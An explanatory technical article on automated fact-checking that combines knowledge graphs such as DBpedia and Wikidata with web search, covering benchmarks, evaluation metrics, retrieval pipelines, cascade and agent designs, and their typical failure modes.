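# Automated fact-checking with knowledge graphs and web search: design choices and failure modes

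## What does each kind of source contribute to checking a claim?

Automated fact-checking uses software to assess whether statements are true. It usually involves picking out the claims in a text that deserve a check, retrieving evidence about them, and claim verification, which means deciding from the evidence whether to treat a claim as supported, refuted or undecided. Some systems search for evidence both on the open web and in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities such as people, places and companies. A large language model then reads the claim together with the evidence and returns a verdict. Gong, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking*, also require a justification, so that a reader can see which facts led to the verdict.

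The usual verdicts are supported, refuted and not enough information (NEI), which applies when the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim. Even trained people find it hard to distinguish refuted from NEI. In *FEVER*, a benchmark of claims about Wikipedia content, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) told annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" NEI when the evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. In *HoVer*, a benchmark whose claims draw on several articles, Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) found that a further annotator matched the majority label on only 63% of a sample of 100 claims. Agreement rose to 90% when they merged refuted and NEI into one "not supported" class. In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) instead added a fourth verdict, conflicting evidence or cherry-picking, for claims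 on which sources legitimately disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context.

### How a knowledge graph stores facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example Barack Obama, birthPlace, Hawaii. Obama and Hawaii are nodes in the graph, and birthPlace is the link between them. Each node also links to the other facts the graph holds about it. Following one link is called a hop. Checking the claim "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" takes one hop. Checking "Barack Obama was born in the United States" may take two, from Obama to Hawaii and from Hawaii to the United States.

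Two public graphs, DBpedia and Wikidata, recur in this work. DBpedia, which dates from 2007, consists of triples that software extracts from Wikipedia, largely from infoboxes, the panels of basic facts beside many articles. Wikidata followed in 2012. Volunteers edit its facts directly, and it also takes in bulk imports from Wikipedia and from specialist databases such as the Gene Ontology (Zhao and Takeda, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, 2025). Wikidata is far larger, with over 120 million entities, but its open editing lets in errors. The simplified copy of DBpedia in *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (2024) has 4.9 million entities, 633 relations and 16.9 million triples.

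The two graphs also differ in how they record facts that hold only for a time. Wikidata attaches qualifiers to a statement, so the entry that Obama held the office of US president has a start date and an end date. DBpedia sometimes creates a separate entity for the period, such as "Kathy Greenlee, Tenure 1" for one official's time in a post. The 2024 simplified copy omits these entities. A checker that reads only the triple, without its dates, can mistake a former office for a current one.

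Neither graph is complete, so fact-checkers need the open-world assumption, under which a fact missing from the graph is unknown, not false. If the graph has no triple about a politician's brother, the claim that she has one stays undecided. To refute a claim, the graph must contain a fact that contradicts it. A person has only one birthplace, so the Hawaii triple refutes "Barack Obama was born in Kenya". But a person can have several citizenships, so a triple linking Shakira to Colombia leaves the claim about Canada undecided, as do the FEVER guidelines. Gong and colleagues criticise earlier graph-based checkers for assuming that the evidence must exist somewhere in the graph.

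### What each source covers

The main attraction of a graph is that its evidence is precise and easy to trace. *FactKG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for checking claims against DBpedia, argues that the inferential link between textual evidence and a verdict is often unclear. In a graph, that link is a path a person can follow. For example, the benchmark includes the claim that the cruise ship AIDAstella "was built by a company in Papenburg". Two triples settle it by giving the ship's builder as Meyer Werft and Meyer Werft's location as Papenburg. Anyone who doubts the verdict can examine and dispute either fact.

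The main weakness of knowledge graphs is coverage. Entities in the simplified DBpedia copy have 6.8 links on average, and a well-known person or country has many more than an obscure one. The relations mostly describe settled attributes such as a birthplace, spouse or location. Graphs hold much less about what people argue over in public, such as what happened at an event, what someone said, what caused a change, or what came out in yesterday's news. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discuss the claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks. The claim rests on the idea that making the vaccines requires a chemical extracted from sharks, and a checker has to find that reasoning before it can assess the claim. A graph is unlikely to link vaccines to shark deaths, and under the open-world assumption a missing link would not show that the claim is false.

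The web does cover such matters, through news reports, transcripts, official statistics and explanatory articles. *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021) tested the same checker with different text sources. Wikipedia worked best for FEVER claims, which come from Wikipedia. On real-world claims, Google search reached 61% accuracy, compared with 38% for Wikipedia.

Web pages come with no guarantee of quality. Search engines and text-ranking models favour passages that resemble the query, and a page that repeats a falsehood may match the query more closely than a page that corrects it. A search for "Barack Obama was born in Kenya" can return pages that assert the rumour, report on it or debunk it, all in similar words. For this reason, Gong and colleagues use web evidence to widen the inquiry but give graph facts more authority.

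The date of a web page also matters, because a page published after the claim may contain a finished fact-check, which makes a test of the system too easy. Schlichtkrull and colleagues restricted their annotators' search tool to documents from before the claim and barred the original fact-checking article as evidence. They still estimate that about 6% of the answers in their development set came from fact-checking sites.

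Knowledge graphs and web pages are also less independent than they look. DBpedia is extracted from Wikipedia, Wikidata imports from it, and many web pages copy from it. When a triple and a web page agree, both may come from the same Wikipedia edit.

### From path scores to search agents

Early checkers used the graph alone. *Computational fact checking from knowledge networks* (Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues, 2015) turned DBpedia into a network of 3 million entities and about 23 million links. To assess a statement such as "Rome is the capital of Italy", the method looked for a short path between the two entities. Paths through very general entities counted for less. The score was 1 / (1 + the sum of log k), where k is the number of links at each intermediate entity. With natural logarithms, a path through one entity with 10 links scores 0.30, and a path through one with 10,000 links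 scores 0.10.

They first deleted any direct link that would have given the answer away. A true statement then outscored a false one at least 95% of the time in three subject areas, but only 61% of the time for US state capitals. The method ignored the relation in the statement, so it could not handle negation or tell one kind of connection from another, and the network left out dates and measurements. *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking* (2017) introduced versions that favour paths whose relations resemble the one in the claim. However, *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods often assume one fact at a time and entities that are already in the graph. Ordinary sentences can contain several facts and mention entities that the graph lacks.

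FEVER moved much of the field to text in 2018. Its systems had to find the right Wikipedia pages, select sentences and then classify the claim. Language models later took over more of the work. The system in *FLEEK* (2023) sends the same question to a knowledge graph and a web search engine because the graph's coverage is limited. In other systems, called agents, the model chooses the next action. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent, FIRE, that decides at each step whether to give a verdict or search the web again. *DeLIVeR* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach a model to split a claim into questions that guide a search through a graph.

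### Benchmarks and measures

Six benchmarks come up repeatedly, and they differ most in where the evidence comes from.

- FEVER has 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences and often altered; the evidence is the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages.
- FEVER 2.0, from 2019, adds adversarial claims, meant to trip up existing systems, with Wikipedia again as the evidence.
- HoVer has about 26,000 claims that need evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles.
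- FactKG has about 108,000 claims, with DBpedia triples as evidence and only two verdicts, supported and refuted.
- LIAR-New, by Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, has 1,957 statements that the US fact-checking site PolitiFact assessed from late September 2021 onwards; it supplies no evidence collection, so systems search the web.
- AVeriTeC has 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, with web pages as evidence; it also supplies a store of roughly 1,000 web articles per claim, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025).

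The origin of the claims affects what a score means. In FactKG, most refuted claims are true sentences in which the researchers swapped an entity or a relation, so the graph is certain to cover the topic. In LIAR-New, annotators judged 449 of the 1,957 statements impossible to check because they lacked essential context or made no checkable claim. The verdicts in AVeriTeC are uneven because journalists tend to pick doubtful claims. In its test set, 62.0% of claims are refuted and only 6.2% have the NEI label.

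*Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, notes that accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is a poor guide when some classes are much larger than others. Suppose a checker reads 100 claims, of which 20 are true and 80 are false. It returns "supported" for 10 of the true claims and 4 of the false ones, and "refuted" for the rest. Its accuracy is 86%, even though it wrongly refutes half of the true claims.

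| Measure | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all verdicts is correct? | 86 of 100 = 86% |
| Precision (supported) | When the checker returns "supported", how often is it right? | 10 of 14 = 71% |
| Recall (supported) | What share of the true claims does it find? | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| F1 (supported) | What is the harmonic mean of precision and recall? | 59% |
| Balanced accuracy | What is the average of the accuracies on each class? | (50% + 95%) / 2 = 72.5% |

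A program that always answered "refuted" would reach 80% accuracy on these claims but only 50% balanced accuracy. On the AVeriTeC test set, which has four verdicts, it would reach 62% accuracy and 25% balanced accuracy. When there are several verdicts, researchers often use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict.

When a checker abstains by returning NEI for a true claim, its recall on supported claims falls but its precision stays the same. A graph with reliable facts and many gaps should therefore give high precision and lower recall. Kolli and colleagues found this pattern when they used DBpedia alone (precision 0.944, recall 0.734).

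### The steps of a combined pipeline

Kolli and colleagues built a graph-first cascade, which checks a claim against the knowledge graph and searches the web only if that yields no verdict. Other systems reorder or repeat some steps, but fact-checking includes most of the following steps, illustrated with the claim "Barack Obama was born in Kenya".

1. Entity linking matches the names in the claim to entries in the graph, in this case Barack Obama and Kenya.
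2. A query in SPARQL, the standard query language for graph databases of triples, fetches the facts around those entries. The result is a subgraph, the small part of the graph that concerns this claim. Kolli and colleagues stay within one hop.
3. A ranking model keeps the most relevant triples, five in their system. These form the evidence packet, the limited set of material that goes forward.
4. The judge, a model call that reads the claim and the packet, returns a verdict. If the packet includes the Hawaii triple, the judge should return "refuted" and the cascade stops.
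5. If the verdict is NEI, the system rewrites the claim as search queries and turns to the web. Kolli and colleagues use three to five queries and collect up to 100 snippets.
6. Filters discard irrelevant or unreliable text. In the Kolli system only the five snippets with the highest relevance scores remain.
7. Some systems convert the remaining text into triples and add them to the subgraph, as Gong and colleagues do. Others leave it as text.
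8. Where the graph and the web disagree, the system has to weigh them against each other. Provenance, the record of which source each piece of evidence came from, makes this possible.
9. The system assesses sufficiency, meaning whether the evidence is enough to settle the claim, beyond being relevant to it. The agent that Gong and colleagues built can respond to a gap with another hop or another search.
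10. The judge gives the final verdict, usually with a justification. Pavlíček and colleagues add validation rules that compare this verdict with the judge's own assessment of each passage, and these can replace it with NEI.

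## How does an agent find the relevant facts in a knowledge graph?

A graph lookup covers the first three steps of the pipeline: entity linking, retrieval and ranking. Each step depends on the ones before it, so linking to the wrong entry leads to wrong evidence.

### Matching names to entries

For entity linking, Kolli and colleagues use ReFinED, a model that finds the names in a claim and gives each one a Wikidata identifier. If ReFinED returns nothing, their system tries the entity linker in spaCy, an open-source library for processing text. The system takes its facts from DBpedia, so it then follows a sameAs link from the Wikidata entry to the DBpedia entry for the same thing. Gong and colleagues use spaCy to find the names and Wikidata's search interface to match them with entries. They take their facts from Wikidata, so they don't need to map the entries to another graph.

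Many names belong to more than one entry. The claim "Michael Jordan was born in Brooklyn" is true of the basketball player, but if the linker chooses the computer scientist Michael I. Jordan, the lookup returns a different birthplace and the judge receives a triple that appears to refute the claim. A graph-first cascade stops there, without running the web search that might have exposed the mistake. ReFinED reduces the risk by taking the surrounding words into account, whereas a search interface receives only the name. Kolli and colleagues warn that small linking mistakes can lead to wrong verdicts, but they do not measure how often this happens, and the error analysis by Gong and colleagues has no category for linking mistakes.

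A linker can also miss a mention. ReFinED recognises many alternative names through dictionaries and Wikipedia redirects, but not every paraphrase, so it should link "Obama" but may miss "the senator who beat Hillary Clinton in the 2008 primaries". The Kolli system skips any mention it cannot link. If it links nothing, the evidence packet is empty and the claim should go on to the web. A partly linked claim is harder to handle, because the packet covers only part of the claim but may still look relevant. Claims without names are also difficult, because spaCy's entity extraction mainly picks out names, dates and amounts. A claim about vaccines and sharks, for example, may give the graph search no entity to start from.

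Searching by meaning could help with paraphrases. Wikimedia Deutschland announced in *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) that a free vector database for Wikidata went online on October 1, 2025. According to Wikidata's *Vector Database*, the database represents each entity as a long list of numbers that captures its meaning, so a search can find related entries even if they share no words with the query. The entry closest in meaning may still be the wrong one, so a checker needs to confirm the match.

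### Fetching the triples around an entry

Once the system has an entry, a short SPARQL query can fetch the surrounding triples. This one collects every DBpedia triple that has Barack Obama as its subject or its object:

```
SELECT ?s ?p ?o WHERE {
  { dbr:Barack_Obama ?p ?o . }
  UNION
  { ?s ?p dbr:Barack_Obama . }
}
```

Terms that begin with a question mark are blanks for the database to fill in. The line before UNION matches outgoing links, such as (Barack Obama, birthPlace, Hawaii). The line after it matches incoming links, such as a triple that gives Obama as someone's spouse. Kolli et al. and Gong et al. retrieve links in both directions.

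Wikidata queries work the same way but use numbered identifiers instead of names. In MediaWiki's *Wikidata Query Service/User Manual*, the fact that Washington DC is the capital of the United States appears as `wd:Q30 wdt:P36 wd:Q61`. The prefix `wdt` limits the query to the values that Wikidata ranks highest, in this case Washington. Wikidata also lists New York and Philadelphia as US capitals, with qualifiers for the dates, but a query needs a longer form with other prefixes to reach them. If a checker uses only the short form, the evidence it retrieves for "Philadelphia was once the capital of the United States" will contain only Washington, and the judge may refute a true claim.

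A query for everything connected to an entity usually returns far more than the judge needs. Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, counted an average of 52.5 triples within one hop of the entities in each FactKG test claim. Systems differ in how they pick out the few that are relevant to the claim.

### Keeping five triples from one hop

Kolli and colleagues use a simple method that needs little computation. They retrieve only triples within one hop of each linked entity and use a handmade blacklist to remove metadata relations, which describe the database entry instead of the person or place. They then score each remaining triple with a cross-encoder, a small language model that reads the claim and the triple together and returns a relevance score. The five highest-scoring triples form the evidence packet. The system makes one graph query for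 each linked entity and one call to a larger model for the verdict.

One-hop searches can cover a two-hop path when the claim names both ends of it, because the agent searches from every entity in the claim. For example, the path that settles the FactKG claim about AIDAstella runs from the ship to its builder, Meyer Werft, and then to Papenburg. The claim names both the ship and Papenburg. A one-hop search from the ship finds the builder, and a one-hop search from Papenburg finds the incoming link from Meyer Werft.

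A one-hop search from the entities in a claim fails when the path between them has more than two links. "AIDAstella was built by a company in Germany" may require three: from the ship to Meyer Werft, from Meyer Werft to Papenburg, and from Papenburg to Germany. The search misses the second link because that link includes neither the ship nor Germany.

The limit of five triples can also remove the right answer. The cross-encoder scores each triple separately, so it cannot detect that two triples form a chain. The triple that places Meyer Werft in Papenburg does not mention the ship, and it is ranked against every other triple about Papenburg. Claims with several parts are vulnerable too, because five triples about one part can displace the only triple about another.

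A claim may also name a relation differently from the graph, using "wife" where the graph has "spouse". *FactGenius* (Gautam and Pop, 2024) has a language model choose the relevant relations from a list of those attached to each entity. The model can match "wife" to "spouse", but it can also return a relation name that does not exist. The system therefore compares each name with the real ones by edit distance, which counts the letter changes needed to turn one string into another, and keeps only close matches. It can also recover a relation that the model has assigned to the wrong entity in the claim.

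In tests on FactKG with RoBERTa, an older language model, as the judge, rescuing misassigned relations raised accuracy from 84% to 87% on a reduced copy of DBpedia. On the full graph, accuracy was 84% with or without that step. A simpler method that matched the words of the claim against the relation names reached 78% on the reduced copy.

One of their examples shows how irrelevant triples get into the packet. The claim gives the mass of the asteroid 1097 Vicia as 4.1 kg. FactKG treats the number 4.1 as an entity, so the search also returns links from other things with this value, including the mass of another asteroid, 1999 Hirayama. The packet then contains two masses, 4.1 for Hirayama and 9.8 for Vicia. A judge that overlooks the asteroid's name would label the false claim as supported.

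The benefit of careful selection depends partly on how much text a model can read. Upadhyay and colleagues trained BERT, an older model that reads at most 512 tokens (pieces of words), on 9,645 FactKG claims. About half of the claims in the full training set come with too many triples to fit. Cutting off the excess gave an accuracy of 52.7%, little better than guessing. Most of the improvement came from selecting few enough triples to fit, since ten randomly chosen triples per claim gave 73.5%. Choosing the ten mainly by word overlap gave 77.5%, and choosing them with the help of GPT-4.1-mini gave 78.9%.

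However, they trimmed only the training examples for these comparisons and left the test claims with all their triples, so the results are better evidence about how to train a classifier than about what a judge should read. The same kind of model reached 92.7% when they trained it on all 86,367 claims with no selection.

### Searching outward hop by hop

Gong and colleagues use an expand-and-prune method to reach facts that are further away. It is a form of beam search, which follows several paths at once but keeps only the most promising few at each stage:

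1. The system fetches the incoming and outgoing links of the entities it has linked.
2. A language model ranks the relations by their relevance to the claim.
3. The system keeps the *k* best relations, along with the entities they lead to, and drops the rest.
4. It repeats the process from those entities until it has completed *N* hops.

Without pruning, the search would soon become unmanageable. Entities in the simplified DBpedia copy have 6.8 links on average. If every entity had that many, four hops from one starting point would produce more than 2,000 paths, and well-connected entities would produce many more.

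With pruning, the number of queries and model calls grows linearly with the number of hops. If the system expands up to *k* entities at each of *N* hops, it needs up to *k* × *N* queries. It also needs up to *N* + *k* × *N* + 1 model calls: one per hop to prune the relations, one per expanded entity to prune what it leads to, and one for the verdict. Gong and colleagues chose *k* = 4 and *N* = 4, which gives up to 16 queries and 21 model calls per claim. Their formula includes one query per entity, so sending separate queries for incoming and outgoing links would double the maximum to 32 queries.

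To test whether a wider search is worthwhile, one experiment varied *k* from 3 to 5 and the number of hops, *N*, from 2 to 5, with web search switched off. On FEVER, performance levelled off at *k* = 4 even with few hops. HoVer, whose claims draw on multiple articles, needed at least four hops, and even then the graph did not settle many of the claims. In a separate comparison of system components, graph retrieval alone gave a balanced accuracy of 72.3% on FEVER and 56.3% on HoVer, compared with 50% for guessing.

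Balanced accuracy rose to 76.5% and 64.2% when the model could request further hops. That version also used prompts optimised on samples from FEVER and HoVer, so the extra hops may not explain all the gain.

Beam search can also miss the answer because the model ranks the links at each hop before the search has reached the facts beyond them. Suppose that for the claim about AIDAstella and Papenburg, the model keeps the links to the ship's owner and operator but drops the link to its builder. The search from the ship then never reaches Meyer Werft, even with more hops. A larger *k* makes this less likely but requires more model calls. With four hops, going from *k* = 4 to *k* = 5 raises the maximum from 21 calls to 25.

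### Writing the query first

A language model can also write a specific query without first exploring the graph. Gong and colleagues call this generate-then-retrieve and give ChatKBQA and SymAgent, two systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph, as examples. ClaimPKG applies a similar idea to claims. A small specialised model writes a pseudo-subgraph made of predicted triples, and the system then looks for real triples that resemble them.

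Querying the graph can be fast and precise, because a single query can follow several links without fetching everything around them. Gong and colleagues' main objection is that this assumes the graph contains the fact. That is reasonable for a question-answering benchmark, whose designers make sure the graph contains each answer, but not for claims from the news. An empty result is hard to interpret because the fact may be missing, or the model may have used the wrong entity or relation.

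A query that contains the whole claim can miss the evidence against it. A search for the triple (Barack Obama, birthPlace, Kenya) finds nothing, which leaves the claim undecided, whereas a query with the birthplace left blank returns Hawaii. A system that writes its own queries therefore needs to search for facts that would contradict the claim as well as for the claim itself.

Models also make mistakes when they write queries unaided. *GRASP* (2025) gives the example "Who was the Governor of Ohio by the end of 2011?" To answer it from Wikidata, a model needs the right identifiers and has to handle the dates on which governors took and left office. An unaided model never wrote a completely correct query for this question. GRASP lets the model explore the graph before it settles on a query, and the model may conclude that no suitable query exists. This removes some of the guesswork, but failing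 to find a suitable query does not show that the claim is false.

### How much do the triples help the judge?

Language models already store many of the facts in DBpedia, so retrieving them may add little. Upadhyay and colleagues tested this on 300 FactKG claims sampled to cover the benchmark's claim types. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged each claim once from memory and once with every triple within one hop of the claim's entities. The prompt with triples also included worked examples of reasoning from triples and an instruction to use only the triples provided as evidence.

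The triples raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 71.67% to 84.33% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 74.67% to 84.00%. The 95% confidence intervals for these gains were 6.7 to 18.7 points and 4.0 to 14.7 points, respectively. The gains varied widely between claim types, as the table shows. Some claims belong to more than one type.

| Claim type (number of claims) | GPT-4o-mini, claim only | GPT-4o-mini, with triples | GPT-4.1-mini, claim only | GPT-4.1-mini, with triples |
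|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence (70) | 57.1% | 91.4% | 65.7% | 88.6% |
| Substitution (132) | 87.1% | 80.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Multi-hop (89) | 67.4% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Multi-claim (99) | 86.9% | 84.8% | 82.8% | 87.9% |
| Negation (92) | 66.3% | 76.1% | 70.7% | 82.6% |
| All (300) | 71.7% | 84.3% | 74.7% | 84.0% |

Existence claims account for more than half of the improvement. They state only that an entity has a certain kind of relation, as in "Mo Courtney had a religion". On the other 230 claims, GPT-4o-mini gained a net 14 correct verdicts (about six percentage points) and GPT-4.1-mini gained 12 (about five).

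The gain on existence claims also depends on how FactKG treats missing facts. For example, the triples helped GPT-4.1-mini judge the claim "Keith Haring had a predecessor". Without them, the model relied on memory and interpreted the claim as being about artistic influence. DBpedia has no predecessor triple for Haring, so FactKG labels the claim as refuted. A checker that followed the open-world assumption would treat the missing fact as unknown and return "not enough information" (NEI), so some of the gain would not carry over to it.

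With the triples, GPT-4.1-mini was right about 93.8% of the refuted claims but only 69.9% of the supported ones, although FactKG derives its supported claims from facts in DBpedia. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that it is easier to detect that a fact is absent than to confirm that it is present among dozens of triples.

Triples sometimes made judgments worse. With the triples as evidence, GPT-4.1-mini got 21 claims wrong that it had judged correctly from memory, and got 49 right that it had misjudged from memory. The causes of the errors included large sets of mostly irrelevant triples and confusion over the direction of a relation, such as "prime minister to" and "prime minister of".

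On multi-hop claims, GPT-4.1-mini did not improve, and GPT-4o-mini's ten-point gain was not statistically significant. The one-hop triples may have lacked a necessary link, or the models may have failed to connect the links they had. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Neither model is a reasoning model, so a stronger one might do better with the same evidence.

FactKG also supplies the correct entities for each claim, and the sample includes only claims with at least ten triples. A fact-checker in real use would sometimes link a claim to the wrong entities and would encounter claims that the graph barely covers, so its gains could be smaller.

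### Querying Wikidata in practice

Agents now have better tools for Wikidata than its query service alone. Saadé (2025), of Wikimedia Deutschland, presented a Wikidata server that uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The server lets a model search for entities by keyword or by meaning, look up properties and relationships, and run SPARQL queries. It is meant to reduce how often models invent identifiers or make wrong assumptions about how Wikidata organises its facts.

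The public query service still has strict limits. According to the MediaWiki manual, it stops any query after 60 seconds. Each minute, a client may use 60 seconds of processing time and send 30 failing queries, and each IP address may run five queries at once. The service temporarily refuses requests over these limits and may ban a client that keeps sending them. If each query took one second of processing time, a checker that needed 16 queries per claim could handle fewer than four claims a minute. An agent that keeps retrying faulty queries could also reach the error limit.

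Timeouts can affect verdicts as well as speed. A query that times out returns an error, whereas a query for a missing fact returns an empty result. If an agent treats both as a lack of evidence, an overloaded server can lead it to return NEI for a claim that the graph would settle. *Agentic SPARQL* (2026), which studies agents that query several graphs, lists unpredictable timeouts and variable availability among their challenges. Agents should therefore log failed queries separately from empty results, and retry the failed queries before searching the web.

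Wikidata has also divided its query service in two, with one service for scholarly articles and one for everything else (Wikidata, *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split*). The old service, which covered the whole graph, closed on January 20, 2026 (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Decommission WDQS full graph endpoint (wdqs2009)*). About a third of Wikidata's items describe scholarly articles (Bluerasberry, 2026, *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*). A two-part query can still combine the services, but Bluerasberry, who works on Scholia, a research tool affected by the split, considers such queries too difficult in practice.

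The split makes little difference for most claims about people, places and companies, but it matters for claims about research, such as who wrote a particular paper. Wikidata's editing site still holds all the entries, so an agent may find the paper's entry through the search interface and then get no triples from the main query service. Unless it also tries the scholarly service, it may wrongly conclude that Wikidata has no information about the paper.

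Wikidata's query service runs on Blazegraph, database software that no longer has active developers. *New Database Backend for WDQS*, a proposal that Wikidata's platform team published in 2026, attributes much of the service's instability to Blazegraph and recommends replacing it with a database called QLever. Patel-Schneider's *Benchmarking SPARQL Engines on Wikidata Queries* compared four databases and found that QLever was the fastest and Blazegraph was significantly slower than some of the others. According to Bluerasberry, the move is planned for summer 2027. Queries that depend on Blazegraph's own extensions to SPARQL may then stop working, so developers of fact-checkers should test their query templates beforehand. The Scholia team had to modify about 400 queries when it switched to QLever.

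Developers can avoid the shared limits by running their own copy of Wikidata, which publishes a weekly download of its data. The query software is open source. With a private copy, developers don't have to wait in a queue or risk a ban, and experiments are easier to repeat because the facts do not change between runs. But the copy needs a lot of storage and starts to go out of date immediately.

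## Which source is consulted first, and what decides the switch to the other?

A graph lookup returns triples that may settle the claim, settle part of it or be irrelevant. Fact-checking systems add web search in one of three ways. A graph-first cascade searches the web only if the triples don't lead to a verdict. Parallel retrieval collects triples and web text for every claim and merges them before the system decides on a verdict. An agent chooses after each step whether to search the graph further, search the web or stop.

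### Stopping when the graph gives a verdict

Kolli and colleagues built a system that consults the knowledge graph first and searches the web only when the judge labels a claim NEI (not enough information). The verdict from the web snippets is final, even if it is NEI again. They chose this order because triples are precise and easy to inspect, and because it avoids unnecessary web searches. With a language model and DeBERTa, a smaller text classifier, as the judges, about 23% of the test cases went on to the web.

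That rate probably makes the graph look better than it would on other claims. The main test used FEVER claims, which come from Wikipedia, as does DBpedia's data, and excluded those labeled NEI (not enough information). News claims would need the web far more often.

The effect of the early exit on accuracy is easy to calculate. Let *d* be the share of claims that the graph stage decides, *a* its accuracy on those claims, and *b* the accuracy of the web stage on the rest:

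overall accuracy = *d* · *a* + (1 − *d*) · *b*

If the graph stage decides 77% of claims with 94% accuracy, and web search decides the rest with 85% accuracy, overall accuracy is 0.77 × 0.94 + 0.23 × 0.85, or about 92%. These figures are invented, but the first two are close to what Kolli and colleagues report. Wrong verdicts from the graph stage make up 0.77 × 0.06, or about 4.6% of all claims. Web search never checks those verdicts, so even a perfect web stage would raise overall accuracy to only about 95.4%.

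By the same formula, the cascade's accuracy minus that of searching the web for every claim is *d* · (*a* − *w*), where *w* is the web's accuracy on the claims that the graph stage decides. The cascade is therefore more accurate only if the graph beats the web on those claims, and the graph's average accuracy over all claims is irrelevant. With *w* = 0.96, the cascade would lose about 1.5 points of accuracy but skip 77% of the web searches, which some users would accept.

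A real system has a loss of about this size. Gong and colleagues' agent also starts with the graph and may stop there. On FEVER, it was 91.9% accurate, and 64.8% of its wrong verdicts came from claims it answered from the first subgraph without retrieving anything else. These errors affected about 5% of all claims.

A "not enough information" (NEI) verdict is a weak trigger for switching sources because it occurs when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading, as with a triple about the wrong Michael Jordan.

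The cascade also wastes partial evidence. In the Kolli system, the web judge receives the five snippets without the triples. If the graph settles one half of a claim and the web settles the other, neither judge receives the evidence for both halves.

### Collecting from both sources and merging

In an example from *IMRRF* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model needed both sources to check the claim that the Kentucky Department of Corrections has its headquarters along the Kentucky River. A Wikipedia passage places the headquarters in a building in Frankfort but doesn't mention the river, so the model refuted the claim when it had only that text. Wikidata lists Frankfort as next to the Kentucky River, and with both facts the model supported the claim.

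Their system retrieves from both sources for every claim:

1. A keyword search finds Wikipedia passages about the claim.
2. A model picks up to five entities from the claim and follows their Wikidata links for up to two rounds, keeping at most three links per entity each time.
3. GPT-4o condenses the passages and the graph paths into one summary of up to 300 words.
4. GPT-4o adds three more pieces of evidence from its own knowledge.
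5. The judge reads the summary and the additions, and returns "supported" or "refuted".

The text comes from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and Li and colleagues leave web search to future work. With FLAN-T5-XL, a small open model, as the judge, the system reached 75.0% accuracy on FEVEROUS, a benchmark of complex Wikipedia claims, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier system they tested. On HoVer, accuracy fell from 73.9% for claims that need two articles to 63.0% for claims that need four.

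Merging can hide useful evidence among irrelevant material. When Li and colleagues gave the judge the passages and graph paths without summarising them, adding the graph raised accuracy by 0.4 points on FEVEROUS and 1.3 points on two-article HoVer claims. It lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on three-article claims and 0.8 points on four-article claims. With summaries, the graph raised accuracy on all four sets, but by only 0.1 points on the hardest.

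The same problem can arise without a graph. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) merged evidence from Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google. On AVeriTeC, merging raised Llama 405B's accuracy from 44.4% with Google alone to 57.4%, but it made almost no difference to two of the five models. On LIAR, a benchmark of political statements, all five models scored 8.7 to 12.3 points lower with the merged evidence than with Google alone. Wikipedia and PubMed were weak sources for those statements, so merging mostly added noise.

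The step that draws on the model's own knowledge has a more serious flaw, because it can introduce false evidence. Li and colleagues examined 50 errors on each benchmark and attributed 52% of them on HoVer and 22% on FEVEROUS to invented evidence. One claim concerned an actor who starred in an Irish film and played Marcus Agrippa in the television series *Rome*. The retrieved summary confirmed both roles, but GPT-4o then added that "Alan Leech" and "Allen Leech" were two different actors, and the judge refuted the claim.

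The true share may be higher. Li and colleagues attribute another error to insufficient evidence, but the judge had relied on GPT-4o's false statement that the Braehead shopping centre is on the north bank of the Clyde.

### Letting an agent choose the next source

Gong and colleagues describe their agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step without seeing the whole situation. The agent cannot see what evidence exists, only what its own actions have returned. The model consists of the possible claims, states, actions and observations, and a rule for how each action changes the state. The agent bases each action on the claim and on everything it has done and seen so far:

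π(*H* | *c*, *K*) = π(*a*₀ | *c*, *K*) · π(*a*₁ | *c*, *K*, *a*₀, *o*₀) · π(*a*₂ | *c*, *K*, *a*₀, *o*₀, *a*₁, *o*₁) · …

Here *c* is the claim, *K* is the available knowledge, each *a* is an action, each *o* is what that action returned, and *H* is the whole history. The policy π, which in this system is a language model following a prompt, gives the probability of each action. The reward at the end is between 0 and 1, with 1 for a correct verdict.

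The formalism mainly describes the agent. Nothing in the system estimates transition probabilities or solves for the best action. The language model reads the history and calls one of four tools:

- **Initial graph retrieval** links the entities in the claim and fetches the first subgraph. The agent always starts with this.
- **Graph expansion** adds one hop and prunes the result.
- **Web search** sends a query about whatever is still missing and adds the results to the graph evidence.
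- **Verdict** judges the claim from all the evidence and writes a justification.

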